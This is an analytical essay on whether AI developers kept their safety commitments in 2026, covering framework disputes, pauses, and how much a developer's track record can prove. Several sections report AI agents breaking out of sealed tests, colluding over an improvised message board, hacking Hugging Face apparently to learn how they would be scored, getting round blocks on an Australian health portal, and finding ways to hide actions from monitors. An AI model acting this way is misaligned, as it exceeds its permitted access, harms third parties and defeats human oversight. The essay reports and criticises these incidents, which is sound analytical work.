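OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 5 February, described the launch as the first that OpenAI was treating as High in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had reached the threshold but could no longer rule it out. The cyber safeguards it described were aimed at malicious users and included training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations and restricting some accounts. Gallagher reports that OpenAI conceded on page 29 of the same document that its measures might not appear to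 meet the framework's standard on misalignment.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own rule. Nolan (2026) reported the company's defence in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long sequences of harmful actions without human direction. Its tests had not found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, and its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed. However, OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes.

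Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before releasing the newer model.

The text of the framework mostly supports the critics. The requirement for misalignment safeguards does not mention autonomy, whereas a separate table in the framework explicitly ties another requirement to long-range autonomy. OpenAI took its phrase "in conjunction with" from the neighbouring column, which explains that a model combining cyber skill with long-range autonomy might get past OpenAI's controls. There is some logic to arguing that a safeguard is unnecessary where the danger it addresses is absent. However, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*,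 an outside commentary from April 2025, had also identified cybersecurity as the only category that triggered these safeguards.

The system card's evidence on the model itself is mixed. OpenAI wrote that the results of its simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", but the model solved none of the harder multi-stage attack scenarios that the security firm Irregular gave it. OpenAI may well have been right that the model was not autonomous enough to be dangerous in this way.

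That would not excuse OpenAI's delay in correcting its wording. Its November 2025 *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card said the company expected its models to cross the High cybersecurity threshold "in the near future". OpenAI had about three months to correct the wording, but instead explained what it had meant in the report that accompanied the release. It did give that explanation publicly, which is how critics learned there was something to dispute.

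The accusation also has a gap. The Midas Project complained that the misalignment safeguards were missing before the model's release, but the framework ties them to large-scale use inside OpenAI. To show a breach, an outsider would need to know how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model, and when. OpenAI does not seem to have used this defence, perhaps because its staff were using the model widely.

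The dispute mattered legally because California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The state attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Doubts about the same safeguards came up again in July, in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026).

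### Google's Deep Think update

On 12 February, a week after GPT-5.3-Codex, Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer reasoning before it answers. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's safety framework, as Gallagher quotes it, commits the company to test any update that brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

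When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a further question, the spokesperson added that Google had run additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. Seven days later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety document. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model, so people had used an unannounced frontier model for a week while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

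The inference is reasonable but rests on circumstantial evidence, and the whole account comes from the Midas Project, which also made the accusation. The benchmark comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, because a mode that uses more computing on each question should score higher than the ordinary model even if nothing else is new.

Google's first answer was still poor, because the rule, as Gallagher quotes it, depends on how much better the system performs and so could apply even if the underlying model was the same. The second answer is better, because if Google ran adequate new tests before the launch, it may have kept its promise. The quoted sentence requires Google to run evaluations, not to publish them. But outsiders have only a spokesperson's statement, without the results or even a list of the tests.

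### xAI's limit on lying

xAI promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework. Its first draft, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, and by the Midas Project's reckoning the fuller version arrived in August, six months late. That version contained something most developers avoid, a numerical limit. If a model lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict what it otherwise gives as true, xAI could not deploy it.

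One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI's justification was that it had built the model for coding, so the limit did not apply. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that writes and runs code, because such models often act with little supervision. The company later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. (Gallagher calls this last figure an honesty rate, but the comparison only makes sense if it measures lying.)

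If Gallagher has described the rule fully, this is a breach. xAI had set the limit only a week before and could have written in an exception for coding models then. The benchmark may be a poor test of a coding assistant, which would be a reason to change the limit publicly before the release. The Index is consistent with this, although its reviewers are not neutral. In it, the Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure connecting its thresholds to deployment decisions, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

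xAI looks worse here than OpenAI or Google partly because it wrote a clearer rule. Anyone can see that 71.9 is more than 50, whereas people can argue for months about the meaning of "in conjunction with". A developer that mainly wants to avoid accusations therefore has a reason to keep its rules vague. The Index tries to push the other way by recommending measurable thresholds to most of the leading developers, but unless critics also hold vagueness against a company, the clearer rule will usually bring more trouble.

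### Promises that developers rewrote

OpenAI, Google and xAI all claimed that their existing rules allowed what they did. A developer can also change the rule first.

In April 2025, OpenAI announced a new version of its framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), saying "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to the announcement, as quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI would first rigorously confirm that the risks in the wider world had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

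This escape clause is similar to one Anthropic already had, and OpenAI's duty to announce when it uses the clause has some value. But OpenAI decides whether the first and third conditions hold, and the fourth doesn't specify what its safeguards would be more protective than. AiNews took it to mean the rest of the industry, which would be an easy standard to meet if other developers had become careless.

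The clause also changes what counts as keeping a promise. If a rival releases a dangerous model and OpenAI weakens its own safeguards after following all four steps, it will have kept its promise, because the promise now includes the clause. Someone who had relied on the 2023 version of the framework would see the weaker safeguards as a retreat.

In the same revision, OpenAI tightened some things by making AI self-improvement a separate category with its own thresholds and adding the misalignment safeguards that later caused it trouble. But Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. A tally that recorded only that OpenAI revised its policy would miss the difference between these changes.

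The timing of a rule change matters as well as its direction. The 2025 framework says that if a model reaches the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework as its models approached or reached the critical thresholds. Outsiders have good reason to examine closely what replaces the promise to halt, because a rule that a company changes just as it begins to apply has never restrained that company. Some of the old rules may well have been wrong, for the reasons Karnofsky gives.

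In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its ASL-4 safeguard level by the time it reached ASL-3. It dropped this promise when it reorganised the levels in October 2024, and in May 2025 it activated ASL-3 without the detailed warning tests for the next level that it had once said it would have ready. Anthropic had followed its own procedure for amending the policy, but few people outside the company seem to have noticed the change until a journalist asked about it.

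### How the categories change a score

A promise can have at least five outcomes, and most disagreements about developers' records come from merging some of them.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The developer did what it promised, and outsiders can see that it did | Anthropic's public reporting on its models, as Wang and colleagues scored it |
| Unverifiable | The developer may have done it, but outsiders can't tell | Weight security at the companies that scored zero; Google's extra tests of Deep Think |
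| Reinterpreted | The developer says the rule did not apply, on a reading that others dispute | OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Revised | The developer changed the rule before acting | OpenAI's adjustment clause; the four weakened pause commitments |
| Breached | The developer acted against the rule in force | xAI and Grok Code Fast 1, on the Midas Project's account |

The scores in the White House study show how much the second row matters. The headline figures count every zero against the company. One alternative is to count zeros only on the seven questions about public reporting, where failing to publish is itself a failure to do what the company promised, and to leave out the other zeros as unverifiable. A stricter alternative is to look at those seven questions alone. Recalculating from the scores that Wang and colleagues published gives these results:

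| Company | Every zero counts | Unverifiable promises left out | Public reporting only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% (25 of 30) | 93% (25 of 27) | 71% (5 of 7) |
| Anthropic | 80% (24 of 30) | 100% (24 of 24) | 100% (7 of 7) |
| Google | 77% (23 of 30) | 96% (23 of 24) | 86% (6 of 7) |
| Meta | 67% (20 of 30) | 91% (20 of 22) | 71% (5 of 7) |
| Apple | 13% (4 of 30) | 40% (4 of 10) | 14% (1 of 7) |

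OpenAI leads in the first column and Anthropic in the other two. Meta's score rises from 67% to 91% in the second column, which excludes unverifiable promises, because most of its zeros were on matters it had never promised to publish. The first column is too harsh because it counts silence as failure, while the second is too generous because a company can improve its score by saying nothing. An honest summary would separately report the unverifiable share, which is eight of Meta's 30 promises and 20 of Apple's.

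Reinterpretation has a similar effect on a single case. The Midas Project says OpenAI broke a rule in its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first time the rule applied, but OpenAI reads the rule differently and says it committed no breach. If developers can settle such disputes themselves, they will rarely be found to have broken a promise. A fairer test is how a careful reader would have understood the rule before the dispute began, with any clarification applying only from the day the developer publishes it. By that test, OpenAI's conduct was closer to a breach than to a kept promise, though it is still unclear how OpenAI used the model internally.

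Revisions to safety policies are the hardest to score. It makes sense to count a revision against a developer when it loosens a promise that people were relying on, and to count it more heavily when the promise was about to take effect. If every revision counted as a kept promise, a developer could excuse almost anything by amending its policy first, while counting them all as breaches would deny OpenAI credit for adding AI self-improvement to the risks it tracks.

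Critics can also make a developer's record look worse by treating other statements as promises. *Artificial Guarantees*, a list compiled by ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, compares what AI companies and their leaders have said with what they later said or did. Several entries concern lobbying. For example, Anthropic's chief executive said that governments should create testing and auditing regimes, and the company then lobbied against testing and auditing proposed in California. That may be hypocritical, but a company can support audits in general and oppose a particular version of them. Another entry contrasts Sam Altman's warning that AI could mean "lights out for all of us" with his later, calmer predictions. The change may be a reason to doubt his judgment or candour, but he had not promised to keep giving such warnings.

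## What developers did when safety was costly

Developers can keep most of the promises that researchers have scored, such as publishing reports on their models, without giving up much. Occasionally, though, a developer has had to choose between safety and something it badly wanted, such as computing power, a large customer or a head start on a rival. These choices are better evidence about a developer if it gave up a lot, acted before outsiders pressed it to, and kept to its decision, and if someone else confirmed what it did.

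### The Superalignment team's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. Research teams at AI companies compete fiercely for computing power, so OpenAI was promising to give up a scarce resource.

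In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team had never come close to getting this share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The report cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team. Leike resigned that month and wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. Sutskever left as well, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after creating it.

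OpenAI probably didn't intend to spend a fifth of the computing power it had in July 2023 on the problem, since it kept refusing requests from the people it had hired to work on it. It could still say that it hadn't strictly broken the promise. The four years run until July 2027, the announcement didn't say how much the team would get each year, and other teams took over some of the work. The promise also covered only computing power "secured to date", which became a smaller share of the total with every new data centre. OpenAI has never published figures that would settle the matter, so the evidence comes from anonymous sources and from Leike, who spoke on the record.

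OpenAI gave up nothing when it made the promise, and it also used the announcement to recruit. Keeping the promise required a tradeoff later, each time the team asked for chips that another team wanted.

### Anthropic's refusal to the Department of War

Anthropic faced a more public choice in February 2026, when the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had a contract with the department worth up to $200 million, but it would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. In a statement on 26 February, Dario Amodei said current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. He also said the department had threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, and to compel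 it under the Defense Production Act, if it did not give way.

Anthropic refused. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced the supply chain designation, a label meant for companies that might let a foreign adversary into American systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Anthropic sued, and its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law.

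This is the clearest case of a developer accepting a large loss for a principle. Anthropic resisted government pressure to loosen its restrictions. The president and the defence secretary announced the penalties themselves, so readers don't have to rely on the company's account of what happened. Anthropic also kept its position after the penalties came, when it could have tried to have them lifted by agreeing to the department's terms.

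The refusal did bring some commercial benefits. Claude's app topped Apple's US download chart that weekend, and many AI researchers, whom Anthropic needs to recruit, admired the decision. The eventual loss also looks small beside the company's growth. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But its leaders could not have known in February how small the loss would look, and a company that cared only about revenue would probably have signed.

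The refusal is a less clear guide to what Anthropic would do if its own tests showed a catastrophic risk. Anthropic was limiting what a customer could do with a model it had already released, rather than withholding a model because it was dangerous. It had dropped its commitment to withhold dangerous models two days before Amodei's statement.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be sealed. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed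 mainly to be trying to find out how the test would be scored. They also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its technical report, OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The message board predated the attack. According to thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had for months been training models that had access to such a board, and noticed this only after the break-in.

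OpenAI explained its response to the incident in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. Immediately after the incident, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed the affected work case by case to decide what could safely resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success) on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

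The second reason OpenAI gave for slowing down was preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI decided on 7 August that this was possible and began monitoring all use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI says the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure for either. It does say that automated systems now check its models' activity as they work, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. If OpenAI keeps this up, monitoring may prove a larger sacrifice than the two weeks, because the computing power it needs grows with the company's research.

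OpenAI also admitted that its earlier monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The pause therefore partly made up for precautions OpenAI had skipped. OpenAI deserves some credit for stopping, since it could have patched the hole and carried on, but it acted after its agents had attacked another company and that company had disclosed the attack publicly.

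Fortune reported that during the pause OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run.

On 30 July Anthropic announced the three break-ins by its own models, which it had found by reviewing its tests after the Hugging Face attack. In a post at the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. Anthropic deserves more credit for the announcement than for the suspension, because no victim had exposed the break-ins first. Any developer would have had to stop its tests after learning that they were reaching real companies.

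### OpenAI's second pause

On 20 September, another OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, which it used to contact an outside chatbot. Five days later, OpenAI said it was pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the company's second pause in three months.

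This time OpenAI caught the problem itself. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, the company said the alarm came from a monitor, a second model that watches the one in training. The escape also seems to have done far less damage than the July attack. OpenAI nevertheless stopped more of its work, which suggests that it had become more cautious over the summer. But it was under much more scrutiny by then, so we can't tell how much of the change was due to outside pressure.

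OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents attack its own defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement saying that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes (the sealed environments meant to contain them), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and improved its monitoring and its means of shutting models down. It resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

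OpenAI justified resuming by pointing to this work as a whole. It added that the tests had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. This assurance is limited because there could still be a route that takes some skill, and OpenAI was worried about these models because they are skilled hackers. OpenAI also designed the tests, interpreted the results and decided that it had done enough.

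The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published a pilot review on 22 October that described several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

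OpenAI resumed training more than three weeks before announcing it on 23 October. For most of that month, outsiders could reasonably have believed that training was still paused. A rival deciding whether to slow down, or a legislator deciding whether the industry was restraining itself, would have relied on outdated information.

Some of the safeguards have outlasted the pause. In November OpenAI described Control Room, a system that can halt any of its research models within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Before a model produces an answer, the software running it must get authorization from Control Room, and in research on frontier models, a Control Room failure blocks every request. The Insider also reports that any task in which a model acts as an agent now requires an approved safety justification. If these changes work as OpenAI describes, they are useful and make it easier to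 stop a model next time.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Late in September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. According to Reuters' summary of the report, the model sometimes did things in internal tests that nobody had authorised.

Holding back a nearly finished model is a much better test of a developer than pausing research, because the developer has already paid for the training and customers are waiting. If OpenAI had released the model, outsiders might not have learned about the test results until something went wrong, so in that respect it acted early. But it held the model back within days of its second pause and a public rebuke from the Australian government, when another incident would have been extremely damaging.

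A model that ignores the limits of its task is also a bad product. Few companies would give such a model access to their files and accounts, so OpenAI may have lost less by waiting than the word "shelved" suggests. It also kept selling its other models. Four days after announcing the September pause, it released a new model that it rated Critical in cybersecurity, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026). The two decisions are compatible, because a company can stop training and still sell models it has already trained, but the release shows that the pause affected little of OpenAI's business.

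### How long Australia waited

Admitting a failure can also hurt a developer, and the dates of such admissions are unusually informative. In June 2026 an OpenAI research team asked an internal model to look into public spending on medicines. The model was repeatedly blocked on a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It got around the blocks and reached files that were not public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the model may also have written files to an internal server, though investigators were still checking this.

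News reports disagree about when the breach happened. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives 18 July, while Tom's Hardware gives 18 June. The June date is almost certainly right. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that government documents tabled in November date the breach to 19 June Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
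|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gets into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI has noted the breach internally |
| 18 August | OpenAI publishes its account of the Hugging Face pause |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a general Services Australia inbox |
| 15 September | Services Australia tells the national cyber security centre |
| 16 September | OpenAI publishes a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, with six cases |
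| 22 September | OpenAI gives Australian officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |

Australia learned of the breach 84 days after it happened. OpenAI apparently didn't notice it for about the first eight weeks, which was a failure of monitoring. The remaining 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the breach and did not tell Australia. During that time it published an account of the Hugging Face pause that did not mention Australia, and it began releasing its new flagship model. Nothing shows that OpenAI delayed notifying Australia because of the launch, though outsiders could reasonably wonder whether it did.

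OpenAI has a partial defence. It was reviewing a huge amount of its models' past activity, and has since told more than 100 organisations about incidents. The portal held aggregate statistics, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the company as saying it found no evidence of access to patient records. A company with a long list of incidents might sensibly start with the most dangerous. But a short warning to a government doesn't require a finished investigation, and according to Albanese, Sam Altman conceded that OpenAI's procedures "were not up to scratch here".

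The Australian government also made mistakes. It had not detected the breach, and staff checked the inbox only once a day. KBIA reports that officials weren't confident they understood what the agent had done until the briefing on 22 September. The government then published the news within two days and said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

OpenAI's new reporting framework did not include the case. According to Tom's Hardware, incidents affecting a third party go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track", where it aims to publish an initial notice as soon as it can. Delaying publication makes sense for security, because a public report could help other attackers before the victim has fixed the weakness, but this doesn't explain why the victim had to wait.

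Both companies were bad at noticing what their models were doing, but Anthropic was much quicker to disclose it once it knew. It announced its three break-ins two weeks after Hugging Face had gone public, although the earliest had by then gone unnoticed for about three months.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Unlike all the earlier slowdowns, the one Amodei announced on 30 November delayed the pretraining of Anthropic's next model, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text and other data. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Anthropic would use the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment.

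Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. At six weeks, it was the longest of the year's pauses and, if that is true, the only one that a developer began before something had gone wrong. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of Anthropic's lead over a rival three months behind.

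The delay may be less of a sacrifice than this implies. It does not affect any product Anthropic currently sells, and the company can keep improving its existing models in the meantime. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one group of models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that an employee would expose it. This is some reassurance, but only if an ordinary employee could tell a safety delay from a convenient gap in the schedule.

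The movement of staff is more persuasive. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to work that includes alignment. Hundreds of people inside the company would know if this had not happened, and engineers who can do this work are hard to replace. Anthropic hasn't said how long the transferred employees will stay in their new jobs.

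WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement. One day's trading in a company listed less than two weeks earlier is weak evidence, and the shares may have risen for other reasons. But the rise does count against the idea that a developer's share price will automatically fall if it slows down.

### Whether the pauses refute Karnofsky

In February, Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* defended dropping Anthropic's pause commitment. Karnofsky wrote that he did not believe any frontier developer would unilaterally pause or slow down significantly "on the basis of this sort of policy", and he concluded that little was lost by admitting it. Within ten months, two of the leading developers had slowed down a total of four times.

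| Slowdown | What stopped | How long | What prompted it, by the developer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible Critical rating |
| Anthropic, summer | External cyber evaluations and some riskier training | Several weeks | Its models' break-ins and a wider review of security |
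| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | A research model's escape to the internet |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | A decision to raise its own standards |

These events meet some of the three conditions in Karnofsky's sentence better than others. The pauses were unilateral, in that neither company waited for the other to agree. But Anthropic may have felt freer to delay because its main rival had recently lost time too. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post estimated that OpenAI had already lost about as much time to safety problems as Anthropic was now giving up.

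The 2026 pauses were far shorter than the one Karnofsky had in mind, which Anthropic's old policy might have required and which he thought could last for years. OpenAI's two stoppages totaled 25 days, during which it kept doing other research and selling its products. Six weeks is a real delay in a close race, but it would not have satisfied the old policy if Anthropic still lacked the safeguards when the pause ended.

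The pauses least clearly meet his last condition, that a policy should be the cause. OpenAI's summer pause comes closest, because one of the company's two stated reasons was that Astra might be rated Critical, a rating that exists only because of the Preparedness Framework. A threshold in a safety policy therefore contributed to a decision to slow down. But the other reason was that OpenAI's agents had just hacked several companies, which would probably have forced it to stop anyway. OpenAI also said it needed an approach that went beyond the framework, and Axios reported that it was already rewriting the document. Its September pause followed another escape.

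A written rule had even less to do with Anthropic's delay. Amodei said the company had "recently decided" on the higher standard. Version 3.0 of its policy and the versions since required a delay only in narrow circumstances, and he did not claim that those had arisen. Karnofsky can cite the delay as support for his argument that a company could still choose to pause without having promised to. It also counts against critics who thought that dropping the commitment meant Anthropic would never slow down.

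So Karnofsky's prediction holds as he worded it, with OpenAI's summer pause as a partial exception, but some of his reasoning looks weaker. He expected a pause by one company to come across mostly as crying wolf, and some rivals to treat it as an opportunity. But after OpenAI's two pauses its main rival also slowed down, and Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its delay. Karnofsky did limit this expectation to a time when the evidence of danger was ambiguous, and it had become much less ambiguous after agents broke into companies and a government website. He may have underestimated how quickly the politics could change.

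A harsher reading of the year is that developers slow down when it suits them. OpenAI faced angry governments and possible prosecution, and further break-ins would have frightened away the businesses it wants to sell agents to, so a short stop to repair its systems was probably in its commercial interest. Anthropic delayed largely to protect its model weights, which are among its most valuable assets, and the delay came eleven days after its shares began trading. A developer with no interest in safety might have made several of the same decisions.

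The pauses still had value. A security flaw that OpenAI fixed for commercial reasons is still fixed, and before 2026 it was far from obvious that a leading developer would stop training its best models for even a week. But no developer in these cases clearly gave up something it would have been better off keeping. Anthropic's refusal to the Department of War remains the better example of such a sacrifice, though it concerned a different kind of risk.

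Six weeks of delay with no visible loss of business doesn't yet meet Zvi Mowshowitz's test of an extended pause at serious sacrifice. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would be much harder to explain as good business if a rival were selling a stronger model by then.

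## How much a good record can prove

Anthropic's refusal to the Department of War is better evidence of its character than its six-week training delay, because a developer that cared only about revenue might also have chosen the delay. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, quantifies this comparison.

### Two imaginary developers

Suppose a developer is one of two types. A steadfast developer usually keeps its word even when that requires a large sacrifice, while an opportunistic one usually keeps it only when that requires little sacrifice. Outsiders can't tell which type they are dealing with, so they start by treating the two as equally likely.

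The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence compares how probable that evidence is for each type:

*LR = P(evidence if steadfast) ÷ P(evidence if opportunistic)*

Bayes' theorem then gives

*odds afterwards = odds before × LR*

Evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive it looks. Here are some invented figures:

| Evidence | If steadfast | If opportunistic | Likelihood ratio |
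|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a cheap promise | 95% | 90% | 1.06 |
| Keeps a costly promise | 90% | 30% | 3 |
| Breaks a costly promise | 10% | 70% | 0.14 |

If the developer keeps ten promises that are easy to keep, the ten ratios multiply to about 1.72, so the odds that it is steadfast become 1.72 to 1 and the probability rises from 50% to only about 63%. Starting again from 50%, keeping one promise that is hard to keep raises the probability to 75%, and breaking one lowers it to 12.5%. The developer would have to keep about 20 easy promises to raise the probability as much as keeping one hard promise does.

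Outsiders mostly want to know what the developer will do the next time a promise is hard to keep. If it is equally likely to be a developer that keeps such promises 90% of the time or one that keeps them 30% of the time, they should expect a 60% chance that it will keep this one. A record of keeping ten easy promises raises that chance to only 68%.

The 30% figure matters most here. If staff would resign and customers would leave over a broken promise, an opportunistic developer might keep even a costly one 60% of the time rather than 30%. The ratio then falls from 3 to 1.5, and keeping the promise raises the probability only to 60%. People who argue about whether the pauses of 2026 were good for business are in effect arguing about this number.

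Multiplying the ratios also assumes that each promise is a separate test. If one compliance team files ten reports as a matter of routine, the last nine add almost nothing to the first, and the probability stays close to 51%. The result also depends on the starting probability. After seeing a developer keep the same promise that was hard to keep, someone who began at 10% ends at 25%, and someone who began at 90% ends at 96%. Two people can therefore reason correctly from the same record and still disagree.

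The calculation also assumes that outsiders learn of every breach. If they discover only three in ten breaches of costly promises, as in the earlier example of promises backed by reputation, hearing of no breach has a ratio of 0.97 to 0.79 and raises the probability from 50% to only 55%. A new chief executive or new investors can also change the developer's type, making old evidence about its character much less relevant.

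### Willingness and competence

Even if outsiders were sure that a developer would try to keep its promises, they would not know whether it was able to. Anthropic left its filters off on the contractor platforms for eleven months, though nobody at the company appears to have decided to break a promise.

Suppose outsiders are 90% sure that a developer will try to apply its safeguards, and think that safeguards it tries to apply have a 70% chance of working. The probability of working safeguards is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. Further proof of good faith could raise that to 70% at most. Raising it further would require evidence of competence, and developers often have little to offer except that nothing terrible has happened so far.

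### Twenty clean releases

Surgeons have made the same kind of claim. In the early years of keyhole surgery, some reported that they had performed a series of operations without a single death. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, explained how little a short series proves. If each operation carries a risk *p*, the chance that *n* independent operations all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

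*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

The approximation is called the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch and colleagues applied it to published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died because the surgeon injured a major blood vessel. The upper bounds for these series ranged from 4 to 120 in 1,000 operations.

If a developer has released 20 models without a catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 15% on the chance of catastrophe per release, and the exact formula gives 14%. At any higher rate, fewer than one in twenty runs of 20 releases would avoid a catastrophe. To support a rate below 1 in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 releases without a catastrophe, which would take 58 years at one a week.

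The 14% is an upper bound, not an estimate, and someone could reasonably think the real risk is far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the available information when an event has not yet happened, and warns that deliberately cautious bounds may backfire when people base decisions on them. For an AI model, that information would include what it can do and how well its safeguards performed in tests. But then the tests justify most of the confidence, and the clean record adds little.

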